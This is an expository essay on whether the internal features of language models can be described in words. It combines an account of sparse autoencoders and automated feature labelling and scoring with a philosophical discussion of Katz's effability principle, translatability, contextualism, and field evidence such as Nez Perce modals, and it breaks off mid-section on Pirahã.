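# Can machine concepts be put into words? The effability thesis and linguistic relativity in AI interpretability

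## What a machine concept is and how it gets a label

The effability principle holds that whatever people can think, they can say in some sentence of a natural language. Linguistic relativity holds that the language people speak shapes how they think. Philosophers and linguists developed both ideas with human speakers in mind. The ideas now matter in practice for AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because researchers there report much of what they find in ordinary words. A large language model computes with a vast number of internal quantities that its makers neither designed nor named. Researchers usually describe one of these quantities with a short English phrase and check how well the phrase fits. How well such phrases can describe the quantities depends partly on the model and partly on language.

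### Concepts, propositions and sentences

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. A person uses the concept of a cat to believe that the cat is asleep, and also to wonder whether to buy one. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out the main views. A concept might be a mental representation, like a word in an inner language. It might be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. Or it might be an abstract object, the meaning that a word or phrase expresses. The ability view is the easiest to apply to machines, because we can test whether a system separates cats from non-cats without first deciding whether it has a mind. Some concepts can be expressed in one word, like "bird", while others need a phrase, like "nocturnal animals that live in trees".

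A proposition is what somebody says or believes. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" and the English sentence "Snow is white" express the same proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), philosophers who accept propositions take them to be the things that are primarily true or false, and also the things people believe, doubt and know. Many of these philosophers think that propositions have parts. On one such account, the proposition that Jason loves Patty contains Jason, Patty and the relation of loving. So when there is no word for one part, it can seem that there is no way to express the whole proposition.

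A sentence is a string of words in a particular language. "Snow is white" is an English sentence, but the proposition it expresses belongs to no language. A sentence also doesn't always spell out the whole proposition. Someone who says "It's raining" usually means that it is raining in a particular place, which the sentence doesn't name. The labels that researchers give to parts of AI models are mostly phrases, such as "words for colours", rather than sentences. The reader has to complete this one as "This part of the model responds to words for colours." That sentence expresses a proposition that is either true or false, so researchers can test it.

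### Activations and features

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The AI company Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes its Claude models as turning words into long lists of numbers before producing words again. A model does its computation in a series of layers, and the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. Activations hold a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but people can't understand the raw numbers by reading them, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

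The simplest way to break down an activation is to look at one number at a time, each the output of a single neuron. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron whose value is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If researchers can also push the model's output towards or away from blue things by changing that value, they have good grounds for linking the neuron to the concept of blue. Most neurons are harder to interpret. Many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models.

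Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to directions, meaning fixed patterns across the whole list of numbers. The working assumption is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stays the same from text to text, and each a measures how strongly that direction is present in this text. To find the directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. One autoencoder studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had about 131,000 directions and typically used fewer than 60 at once.

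A feature is a neuron or direction that responds to some property of the input or influences the output. The weighted sum is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues collect cases where models represent things in other ways. They also warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and that a causal feature may be only one of several places where the model represents the same thing.

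A feature may not match any human category. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the model can learn any distinction that improves its predictions. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". A machine concept is a coherent, reusable distinction that a model draws, whether or not people draw it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that human and machine concepts overlap only in part, and they distrust even the apparent matches. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose value tracked the sentiment of a text closely enough to be called the "sentiment neuron". The name is reasonable, but it may lead readers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, even in cases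 that nobody checked.

### An invented example

A hypothetical feature might respond when a speaker concedes a small point in order to defend a larger one. It would be strongly active on "The hotel is overpriced, I grant you, but nobody who stays there regrets it". It would stay near zero on "I wanted to stay at the hotel, but it was full", which has the "but" without the concession, and on "You were right about the hotel", where the speaker concedes without defending a larger point. Literature has many examples of this kind of concession. In Joyce's *Ulysses*, a professor sums up Roman civilisation as "Vast, I allow: but vile", which The Joyce Project, an online commentary on the novel, identifies as a known rhetorical device.

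English has no everyday word for the move, but it has a rare technical one, *paromologia*, which Merriam-Webster defines as a concession to an adversary that strengthens one's own argument. The word is ancient Greek. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 in Butler's English translation), mentions it as another author's addition and soon afterwards complains of writers with a "craze for inventing technical terms". Hardly any English speaker knows the word, but most readers can recognise new cases from the phrase "conceding a small point in order to hold a larger one".

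### How a feature gets a label

A label is a short natural-language description of what a feature stands for. The explainer is the person or, usually, the language model that writes the label. OpenAI applied automated labeling to the neurons of a language model in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues later scaled it up to millions of features.

They began by running the model over a sample of ten million tokens, mostly web text, and recording where each feature was active. The choice of text affects which features are active. In the autoencoder with 131,000 features, 15% of the features were never active on this sample, and about 30% were active no more than 200 times. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share that was never active fell to 1%. A feature for small concessions might be inactive on a corpus of recipes but active on a corpus of parliamentary debates.

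For each feature, Paulo and colleagues then chose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the words on which the feature was active, and noted how active it was. They gave these to an explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, and asked it for a concise description of what the examples had in common. The label depends on which excerpts the explainer receives. When they used only the strongest responses, the labels were crisp but missed the weaker cases. When they sampled across the whole range, the labels covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. For the concession feature, the strongest excerpts might all be hotel reviews, and the label might be "admitting a fault before recommending something". The full range might yield "contrast between opinions". The right label would be broader than the first and narrower than the second. This stage costs about $200 for a million features.

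The last step is a test on other excerpts. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and has to predict from it where the feature responds. There are three common forms of the test:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.
- In detection, the scorer reads a whole excerpt and judges whether the feature responds anywhere in it.
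- In fuzzing, the excerpt has certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether these are the ones that fit the label.

Detection and fuzzing both score a label by accuracy, and guessing scores 0.5 when the feature responds to half of the excerpts. A label from Paulo and colleagues for feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, which covered nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts and ended with "varied applications and contexts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. Typical results fall in between. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 and 0.76, and more specific features tended to get labels that scored better. The judging model for *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a newer labelling method, was told to be wary of labels such as "things" or "important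 words", which fit almost anything.

Researchers now try to make the test fair. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took the excerpts for writing labels and the excerpts for testing them from separate articles, and had two models write labels and test each other's. It also included harder cases, in which the feature was inactive but a similar feature was active. A similar test of the concession label would include sentences with "but" and "admittedly" that contain no real concession.

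Even so, a good score is weaker evidence for a label than it seems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for features and their labels. Nearly all the excerpts on which a feature responded had been cropped so that the strongest response fell on the middle token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It scored 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The site had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, and under a less favourable assumption about where they fell, the rule still scored 0.880. In the few cases where the middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it, so the result does not prove that they had been exploiting the cue. But the score alone could not show that their answers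 depended on the labels. A better check is to compare correct labels with shuffled ones. On ordinary, uncropped text, one scorer reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

A label can also predict where a feature responds and still misdescribe what it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each label as two claims, that the neuron responds to all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and that it plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. It tested early labels written by GPT-4 this way and found high error rates even among the most confident. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one with no simple pattern in the texts that activated it, but which led the model to produce words about reputation. The concession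 feature's effect could be tested by strengthening it while the model writes and checking whether the model starts granting small points.

Low scores are even harder to interpret. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". But a neuron that mixes several ordinary concepts would also score badly, and so would one labelled by a poor explainer. Poor explainers were a real problem then, since human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's. By the time of Paulo and colleagues' work, the best models' labels scored about as well as a person's. But that work used excerpts only 32 tokens long, so a feature that tracks an argument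 over several pages would get a bad label however good the explainer. These other explanations have to be ruled out before a badly labelled feature can count as an inexpressible concept.

A newer method doesn't use features. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to turn a whole activation into text and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text. The text counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The result is a few paragraphs instead of a phrase, and it can include invented details. For a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one passage quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that the reconstruction goal doesn't require the text to be readable. They keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift.

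### Three questions about labels

A phrase of about ten words is enough to describe the concession feature. It is much less clear that every distinction a model draws can be put into words, including those that no person has ever had a use for.

People can do something without having a word for it. English speakers, for example, often concede small points without knowing the word "paromologia". The lack of an everyday word may only mean that they need a longer description, or it may make the move harder to notice, remember and discuss. It is similarly unclear how much the lack of ready words hinders a researcher who has to describe thousands of unnamed features.

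Does a description count as understanding if no person can take it in? Suppose an accurate label for a feature ran to four hundred pages of conditions and exceptions. It might still score highly on every test above, because the scorer, which uses the label to predict the feature's responses, is a language model.

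## The principle that whatever can be thought can be said

If English has an accurate description for every distinction a model could draw, then a bad label only means that the explainer hasn't found the right description yet. If it doesn't, some features will never get a good label, however capable the explainer. Philosophers have argued over the same question about human thoughts. The most optimistic answer is the effability principle, which holds that every natural language has a sentence for every thought. Navarro-Reyes, in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, describes a closely related principle as a basic assumption that many philosophers of mind and language tacitly share. The American philosopher Jerrold Katz was unusual in stating the effability principle exactly and arguing for it.

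### The idea before Katz

The German logician Gottlob Frege was struck by how much people can express with a few syllables. A speaker can put an entirely new thought into words, and a listener who has never met the thought will understand it. Frege explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts and that the parts of a sentence match them, so anyone who knows the parts can assemble a sentence for a new thought. Katz credited Frege as the first to suggest the effability principle. He also cited the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who held that everyday language is universal, meaning that people can use it to talk about anything they can talk about meaningfully at all. Tarski observed that nobody has settled in advance which words may join an everyday language, so it has room for whatever its speakers come to need. Enos (2022) points out in *Philosophy and Translatability* that Frege treated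 this power of language as a fact to be explained, and that Tarski didn't support the claim with linguistic data either.

Edward Sapir, whom people now remember mainly for linguistic relativity, reached a similar view by studying particular languages, although Katz never discussed him. In 1924, when many scholars ranked languages on an evolutionary scale, Sapir argued that every language is formally complete. A community might lack the vocabulary for Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, he wrote, but its grammar would have everything a translator needed once speakers had added the words. An Inuit speaker with no word for causation, for instance, could still turn an action into a noun and speak of the act of causing. But Sapir claimed only that languages can express whatever experience language is able to express, which leaves room for thoughts that no language can express.

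In 1959, Roman Jakobson claimed without qualification that any existing language can convey all cognitive experience. His evidence came from translation. Speakers of Chukchee, a language of north-eastern Siberia, called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Such examples support the view that a language can find ways to express what other languages already express, but they give no reason to think that every thought can be put into words.

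The best-known wording of the idea is John Searle's principle of expressibility, from *Speech Acts* (1969), which is that "whatever can be meant can be said". Someone who answers "Yes" to "Are you going to the movies?" means that they are going to the movies, and could have said so in full. Searle wanted to show that vagueness, ambiguity and incompleteness are only conveniences, so that philosophers could study what people do with words by studying what sentences mean. Enos objects that such examples show only that speakers can fill in what they left out, and have no bearing on whether a language without any physics has a sentence about neutrinos. Fraissler (2021), in *Thought, Language, and Reasoning*, considers the most pressing counterexamples to Searle's principle, including metaphor, and concludes there is good reason to believe it.

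### Katz's definitions

Katz introduced the effability principle in *Semantic Theory* (1972) and gave it its standard wording in 1978. It is easy to confuse with two other principles that he defined:

- Effability: for every proposition, every natural language has a sentence that expresses it.
- Translatability: for every sentence of one natural language, and every proposition that the sentence expresses, every other natural language has a sentence that expresses the same proposition.
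- Expressibility: for every thought in somebody's mind, there is an utterance of a natural language that expresses it.

Effability and translatability concern what languages contain, while expressibility in Katz's sense, which differs from Searle's, concerns what speakers manage to say. Katz thought expressibility would hold for an ideal speaker under ideal conditions. Real speakers lose track of very long sentences and deeply nested clauses, so a speaker's failure to find the words is no evidence against effability.

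Likewise, if an explainer fails to describe a feature in ten thousand attempts, the cause may be a limit of the explainer rather than of the language. This makes the principle harder to refute but also less reassuring in practice, because a perfect label is no use to a researcher until somebody finds it among the infinitely many phrases of English.

The definitions depend on what a proposition is. Katz identified propositions with the meanings of sentences, and compared this to the discovery that water is H₂O. His evidence was that linguists' judgments about meaning keep matching logicians' judgments about propositions. Linguists find "Charles drinks procrastination" meaningless, and logicians find that it expresses no proposition. Linguists count "Charles drinks prune juice" and its passive version as synonymous, and logicians can swap one for the other without affecting an argument.

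If propositions are what sentences mean, though, the principle is nearly true by definition, since nothing that sentences can't express would count as a proposition. Katz avoided this by also describing propositions as all the thoughts that it is possible in principle to think, even for creatures cleverer than people. The principle is only as strong as the claim that the two descriptions pick out the same things. Katz relied on the first description to answer an objection he had foreseen, that there are more facts than sentences.

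Effability also covers only what is true or false. Ludwig Wittgenstein's early view that people can't put ethics into words is compatible with it, as Enos explains, because on that view ethics contains no propositions to express. Likewise, Katz isn't refuted if an emotion or a religious experience can't be described. The principle does apply to labels, because it is either true or false that a feature responds to a certain kind of text.

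### Katz's case for effability

Enos finds that Katz offered little direct argument for effability and treated it more as an observation than as a hypothesis. According to Katz, speakers almost always find a suitable sentence for what they think, and when they don't, everyone blames the speaker and not the language. Edward Keenan, a linguist who argued with Katz through much of the 1970s, disputed this. He pointed out that people often express their thoughts badly, reminding readers of all the papers they had started and never finished. He saw no way to tell from such failures whether the writer or the language was at fault.

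Failures to find words may have another cause. According to the University of Leeds' *Saying what one thinks*, a thought that pops into someone's head can be a jumble of associated contents, which the person has to work on in words before it has the right form for a sentence. If so, some of these failures are not evidence for or against Katz, because there was no finished thought to express. The observation also rests on a biased sample, because people mostly notice thoughts they can at least half describe, and a thought that language couldn't express would leave little trace in conversation.

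Katz also argued from scientific method. He granted that effability is the strongest possible claim about the power of language, and he counted this in its favour. A weaker principle has to specify what language can't express, and without evidence any such limit would be arbitrary. The evidence he had in mind was a sentence in one language with no equivalent in another. Starting from the strongest claim is a reasonable research strategy, since bold claims are easier to refute, but it is a weak reason to believe the claim. Guessing the highest pitch that people can hear without measuring it would be arbitrary too, but that doesn't show that people can hear every pitch. Katz's test also can't reveal a limit that all languages share, because it only compares languages with one another.

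Katz argued from biology that a creature with a creative intellect would naturally have a means of communication to match, just as other animals have simpler minds and simpler signals. Enos replies that a tool can suit a task well without being perfect for it, and that linguists disagree about whether language is primarily for communication at all. Keenan used the demands of communication to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that a language has to leave things out to be quick to use. In "John told Bill that he was sick", the grammar doesn't settle who was sick. No known language marks all its pronouns to prevent such ambiguity, because listeners can usually tell from the context. Keenan therefore proposed a weaker principle, that people can express any thought precisely enough to communicate efficiently. The fit between mind and language supports Keenan's principle at least as well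 as it supports Katz's.

Katz's most ambitious argument concerned the components of meaning. Linguists can describe speech sounds with a short list of features, such as whether a sound is nasal, and Katz hoped to do the same for meanings. He broke the verb "chase" down into a physical activity, fast movement, following something and the purpose of catching it. If all children inherit the same components and the same ways of combining them, then all human languages can express the same meanings.

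Katz added that these meanings include every possible proposition. His whole case depends on that claim, and he admitted that he had only a "sketch of an explanation" for it. The analogy with sounds doesn't help much, because no language uses every sound the human voice can make. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have since tried to list the basic meanings that every language has a word for. Their list has 65 entries, apart from some grammatical words, and such lists have tended to shrink as linguists survey more languages. Another survey, by von Fintel and Matthewson, found no useful list. These results remove the most obvious way of confirming Katz's theory, but they don't refute it, because inborn components of meaning need not have their own words.

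### Why Katz mostly defended translatability

Effability implies translatability. If a German sentence expresses a proposition, then by effability some Japanese sentence expresses the same proposition, which is all that translatability requires. A single untranslatable sentence would therefore refute both principles.

The implication doesn't run the other way. If there were a thought that no human language could express, every language would have the same gap, and translators would never notice it. Formal languages provide a clean example. In propositional logic, letters stand for whole sentences, and connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" join them together. One version might use only "and" and "not". Another might use only "nor", written ↓, where p ↓ q is true when p and q are both false. Logicians can translate everything in either version into the other. With "nor" alone, "if p then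 q" becomes

((p ↓ p) ↓ q) ↓ ((p ↓ p) ↓ q)

Here p ↓ p means "not p", so (p ↓ p) ↓ q means "p and not q". Joining that formula to itself with ↓ negates it, which gives "if p then q". The translation is long but exact. The two versions are equally powerful, but neither can represent how the word "every" works. *Meaningfulness, the unsaid and translatability* (2015) proposes something similar for natural languages, as a compromise between Katz and the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which translation is generally possible but adds complexity.

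Katz himself sometimes conflated the two principles. He held that effability distinguishes human languages from animal signals and formal logic, and he asked his readers to imagine a porpoise that speaks English. To find out whether the porpoise's native system was a language like ours, he suggested checking whether the porpoise could translate any English sentence into it. Enos points out that this is circular as an argument for effability, because the test compares the porpoise's system with English. Passing it would show that the system can express everything only if English can.

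Katz concentrated on translatability because field linguists can test it by looking for failures of translation. He denied that anyone had found one, but linguists have since challenged this with cases from many languages. Even a perfect record of translation would be weak support for effability, because it has a simpler explanation. If all people share the same biological capacity for language, their languages will be equal in expressive power, whether that power is great or small. According to Enos, Katz seems never to have considered this explanation.

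### What formal languages lack

Keenan's other objection was that Katz had no right to assume that natural languages are free of the limits that formal languages have. His example was the gap between propositional logic and predicate logic, which adds names, properties and the words "every" and "some". Suppose that everyone in a room is a doctor, and that Ana is in the room. It follows that Ana is a doctor. In predicate logic, with R for being in the room, D for being a doctor and *a* for Ana, the argument is

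∀x(Rx → Dx), Ra, therefore Da

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and whatever holds for every x holds for Ana, so the argument is valid. Propositional logic gives each of the three English sentences its own letter, because none contains a connective, and the argument becomes "p, q, therefore r". Since nothing connects the letters, p and q could be true and r false, so the argument comes out invalid even though any English speaker can follow it.

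We could try to repair the translation by replacing "everyone" with a list: if Ana is in the room she is a doctor, if Ben is in the room he is a doctor, and so on. The conclusion about Ana now follows. But the list has to name everybody, it doesn't include the information that it is complete, and for statements about all numbers it would never end. Enos notes that there are mappings from predicate logic to propositional logic that preserve every valid inference. They are highly complex and arbitrary and ignore how the parts of a sentence contribute to its meaning, so hardly anyone would call them translations. Other limits apply to any mapping, however contrived. A language whose only connective is "and" contains no logical truths, so no translation of full propositional logic into it can preserve all the inferences. Tarski also proved that no consistent formal language rich enough for basic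 arithmetic can define which of its own sentences are true.

These results prove that a language can be infinite, precise and useful and still have gaps. They don't prove that English has any, and Katz would have denied that the comparison carries over, since he thought natural languages differ from formal ones in this respect. We can see what propositional logic lacks because we also speak English, which has the word "every". Nobody speaks a language richer than all human languages, so we can't check them for gaps in the same way.

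AI models may give researchers some access to a concept before anyone has put it into words. They can record which texts a feature responds to and measure its effect on the output without a description of it. If a feature behaved consistently but capable explainers had failed to describe it after a long search, it would be a better candidate for an inexpressible concept than any that Katz and Keenan had to discuss. It would still be only a candidate, because the right description might exist and be hard to find.

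### Sentences without a context

Katz's principle requires that a sentence express a thought on its own. He defined the meaning of a sentence as the meaning it has in a "null context", with no information about who is speaking, when or why. He knew that people usually rely on context when they talk. Someone might say "Thank God, he's gone", and expect the listener to know who has left. But the speaker could instead have said that the man who had just asked the stupid question about mind and body had left the room. Katz thought that context lets people use shorter sentences, but that a longer sentence could always express the same thought without it. His longer sentence is not quite free of context, however, since "just" and "the room" depend on when and where somebody says it.

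Contextualists hold that a sentence needs a context to express its full content. In the moderate version, which *Speech act pluralism, minimal content and pragmemes* (2010) attributes to the linguist Robyn Carston and the philosopher François Recanati, words generally have conventional meanings of their own. In radical versions, words need a context too.

Searle's later work has some of the best examples of speakers relying on assumptions they don't state. A customer who orders a steak assumes it won't arrive encased in concrete. If you ask someone to cut the grass and they stab it with a knife, or to cut a cake and they run a lawnmower over it, they have not done what you asked. The word "cut" means the same thing in both requests, and the rest of what the speaker wants comes from assumptions about grass and cakes. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, argues that a speaker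 could state any one of these assumptions but never all of them, because the words used to state them rest on further assumptions.

Searle nevertheless maintained that his principle survived. The best defence Recanati can find for him is that thoughts rest on the same assumptions as sentences, so a sentence can match a thought exactly even though neither is complete by itself. Recanati rejects this defence. If people sold lawns in strips, "Cut the grass" might be a request to slice it. The sentence would mean what it means now, but the request and the wish behind it would be different. Thoughts are therefore definite in a way that sentences are not.

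How much this damages Katz's view depends on what a sentence has to match. In *Contextualism and Anti-Contextualism in the Philosophy of Language*, Recanati rejects the claim that every thought has a context-free sentence that corresponds to it exactly. He cites Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's argument that people often locate events mentally with a kind of private logbook and a map centred on themselves, which no public sentence can fully reproduce.

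A more modest claim is that every statement can be made with a context-free sentence. This argument doesn't refute it, because two people can make the same statement about a man while thinking of him in different private ways. Contextualists reject this claim too. Even a sentence as seemingly context-free as "Some triangles are equilateral" can depend on context, since a teacher might use it for rough triangles on a blackboard, which count as equilateral only by a loose standard. Recanati grants that all these arguments are controversial and that his opponents have replies.

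One reply is that effability comes in degrees. Belleri (2014) describes everyday sentences that seem to leave too much open. "The leaves are green" could be about the surface of the leaves or their natural colour under a coat of red dye, and "Sally is reading an Italian book" may leave unclear in what sense the book is Italian. In other work, Belleri answers that the contextualist argument assumes that thoughts are always fully definite, which they often aren't. A walker who notices green leaves usually has no opinion about dye, so the thought is no more definite than the sentence, which expresses it well enough. A botanist sorting dyed samples has a more definite thought and needs a longer sentence. This seems to avoid Recanati's objection to Searle, because the walker and the botanist have different thoughts.

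Someone who reads a label by itself is nearly in Katz's null context, because they see only a phrase and not the forty excerpts the explainer saw. If the label is "Italian books", the excerpts may have been about books in Italian, books by Italian authors or books printed in Italy, and the explainer may not have noticed the ambiguity. "Books written in Italian" would be better, but it still doesn't settle whether bilingual editions count. Scoring catches some of these problems, because the scorer has to apply the label to new excerpts. But the scorer is usually a language model too, and if it interprets the phrase as the explainer did, the label can score well even though a human reader understands it differently.

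Belleri's reply helps less with features than with people. The walker's thought leaves the question of dyed leaves open, but a feature has a definite value on every text, including texts about dyed leaves, so there is always a further fact for the label to get right or wrong. How much a label should cover depends on what researchers want it for. A rough phrase may be enough to sort features into groups, but someone who plans to switch a feature off to prevent harmful behaviour also needs to know about the unusual cases.

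## Missing words and missing expressive power

When an explainer produces an awkward label, the language may only lack a handy word, or it may lack any way to express what the feature stands for. Vocabulary gaps are common and usually harmless. A lack of any suitable sentence would be a counterexample to the effability principle. Between the two lie descriptions that exist but are too long to be practical, which gives four grades of difficulty:

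- No single word: English has no native word for what German speakers call *Schadenfreude*, but "pleasure at another's misfortune" expresses it. This is a lexical gap.
- No short phrase: some languages of Australia and New Guinea traditionally had no words for numbers. To translate "The cube root of ten is not a rational number" into one of them, a translator would first have to explain whole numbers, then fractions, then roots. The result might run to many pages, though a patient listener could follow it.
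- No phrase that a person could get through: a statement of the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth would outlast any speaker.
- No phrase at all: no sentence of any length expresses the thought.

The first three grades differ only in length, and a single concept can move from one to the next. Speakers of Warlpiri, in central Australia, could specify numbers by combining the grammatical markers for "one" and "two", so that three was "two-one" and four was "two-two". Enos notes that the technique has no upper limit in theory but soon becomes impractical. A thousand would take five hundred repetitions, and a billion would take five hundred million, or more than fifteen years at one a second. When the Warlpiri joined the Australian money economy, they borrowed the English numerals.

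### Too long to say, or impossible to say

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber calls a fact de facto ineffable if the only thing stopping people from saying or thinking it is a lack of time or memory. His example is the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, which make roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. Anyone could state the distance between two particular grains, and the whole fact is just all these statements joined by "and". But at one pair a second, stating it would take about 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe.

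A fact is completely ineffable if people couldn't say or think it even with unlimited time and memory. Hofweber distinguishes ineffability from ignorance. For example, nobody can find out whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but anyone can say that it was odd. A completely ineffable fact isn't paradoxical, because people could still say true things about it, including that they can't state it.

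Only the last of the four grades, then, could contain completely ineffable facts. Hofweber's category is narrower than that grade because it concerns what human beings can represent, not what one language can express. A thought that had a sentence in English but none in Nez Perce would be a counterexample to Katz's principle, but it would not be ineffable for people.

A feature could be de facto ineffable in much the same way as the sand. Suppose it responded to ten million unrelated phrases that the model had memorised. The list would be too long for anyone to recite, even though any single phrase would be easy to state, and no shorter description would be accurate.

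### How to test a paraphrase

To tell whether a phrase fills a gap, we need a standard for when two expressions mean the same thing. According to Enos, people on both sides of the translatability debate have mostly agreed that a translation must at least be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, and that the same sentences must follow from both. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee sameness of meaning, because all logical truths hold in the same circumstances, even when they are about different subjects.

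A thorough test also puts the paraphrase into larger sentences, for example after "not" or "if", because some differences show up only there. One good paraphrase proves that a language can express something, but any number of failed attempts can't rule it out, because a better paraphrase might still turn up. Evidence for a real expressive gap is therefore always inductive, and it is strongest when the grammar rules out the obvious ways to fix a failed paraphrase.

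English can express *Schadenfreude* as "pleasure in another's misfortune". A person feels *Schadenfreude* exactly when they take pleasure in another's misfortune, so the two expressions also match when negated. The case shows only that German uses one word where English uses four. A missing word doesn't even show that speakers lack a use for the concept. The Hopi have no special word for the kiva, a ceremonial room at the centre of their culture. English borrowed "kiva" from the ordinary Hopi word for a building, and Hopi speakers add suffixes to make clear which building they mean.

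French *tu* and *vous* are harder to translate. "Tu es malade" and "Vous êtes malade" both become "You are sick" in English, which drops the speaker's relationship to the listener. Keenan argued that no English sentence conveys this exactly. "You are sick, my dear" and "You are sick, soldier" each specify a relationship that *tu* leaves open. Listing every relationship that suits *tu* fails too, because if none of them held, the English sentence would be false, whereas Keenan thought the French one would be neither true nor false.

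Enos answers that a French speaker addressed with the wrong pronoun might be offended or amused, but wouldn't deny being sick. By that standard, "You are sick" has the right truth conditions, and the distinction it loses is one of politeness. Keenan's reply is that knowing a language includes knowing how to mark such relationships, so leaving them out of its meaning is the theorist's choice.

The loss matters less for labels than for translation, because a label only has to describe a feature. English can't reproduce the social effect of *tu*, but it can describe when French speakers use it. If a feature responded to *tu* but not to *vous*, "French pronoun for addressing one person informally" would be a good start.

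### A gap that grammar helps to create

The most serious of these cases comes from Nez Perce, a language of the Columbia River plateau. About 30 people still spoke it when Deal (2011) described the verb suffix *o'qa* in *Modals Without Scales*, based on work with four speakers between 2007 and 2010. A listener who was offered two blankets for a camping trip could take the same sentence with *o'qa* as "You can take these two blankets" or "You should take these two blankets".

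Deal argues that *o'qa* only means "can", and that Nez Perce has no stronger counterpart in general use. English speakers who hear "You can take these" tend to infer that they don't have to, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. Without a word for "have to", Nez Perce speakers have no reason to draw that inference, so they can use *o'qa* even where taking the blankets is a necessity. Deal compares this to an imaginary English with "some" but no "all", where "Some students passed" would be a good report even when everybody passed.

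The gap appears when "not" is added. Logicians write ◇p for "p is possible or allowed", □p for "p is necessary or required", and ¬ for "not". If p is "you go", then "You don't have to go" is ¬□p, which is equivalent to ◇¬p, "you are allowed not to go". A language without □ could therefore express the same meaning with ◇ and "not", provided that "not" can apply to the verb alone.

In Nez Perce it can't. The word for "not" has to come before the verb and applies to everything after it, and *o'qa* is attached to the verb, so the only reading is ¬◇p, "You can't go". When Deal offered a speaker such a sentence as a way to tell someone they didn't have to leave, the speaker said it belonged to "a different conversation".

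Speakers found other ways to get the point across, but their answers often had different truth conditions:

| English prompt | Speaker's Nez Perce answer, in English | A situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| They don't have to wait. | They won't wait. | They wait by choice. |
| You don't have to remember it. | I'm not making you remember it. | Somebody else requires it. |
| If I need to call the doctor, I will. | If the doctor could help me, then I will call him. | The doctor could help, but the illness will pass anyway. |

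Deal concluded that the data cast doubt on any strong form of effability as a universal of language. The case is stronger evidence than a missing word alone because there is a reason the obvious paraphrase fails. Enos compares Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, which also lacks a word of this kind for necessity but whose grammar doesn't prevent speakers from saying ◇¬p ("possibly not p"). The same lexical gap therefore limits what Gitksan speakers can express much less.

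The evidence still falls short of proof. One speaker rendered "If I have to go in, I will" as "If the rule says, 'Enter!', then I will enter", which seems to keep the truth conditions whenever the obligation comes from a rule. It wouldn't work for a need that comes from hunger or illness, but other phrases might cover those cases one by one. Enos reports that by 2014 Deal had reached the milder conclusion that field sessions record what speakers can say at a given time, and that given long enough, speakers will find a way to express anything, extending the language if necessary. This conclusion is compatible with the view that languages can grow to meet any need. It helps Katz less if the extension has to be new grammar, and in any case it concerns what speakers could do to their language rather than what its sentences already express.

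### A gap that may come from the translation

Other reported gaps may come from how a linguist translates. Daniel Everett, who spent years with the Pirahã people of the Brazilian Amazon, claimed in 2005 that their language has no words for "all", "each", "most" or "few". One of the disputed sentences contains the word *'ogi*, which Everett took to mean "big". He translated the whole sentence idiomatically as "We ate most of the fish", but literally as a statement about "my bigness at a bigness of fish" and a smallness left uneaten.

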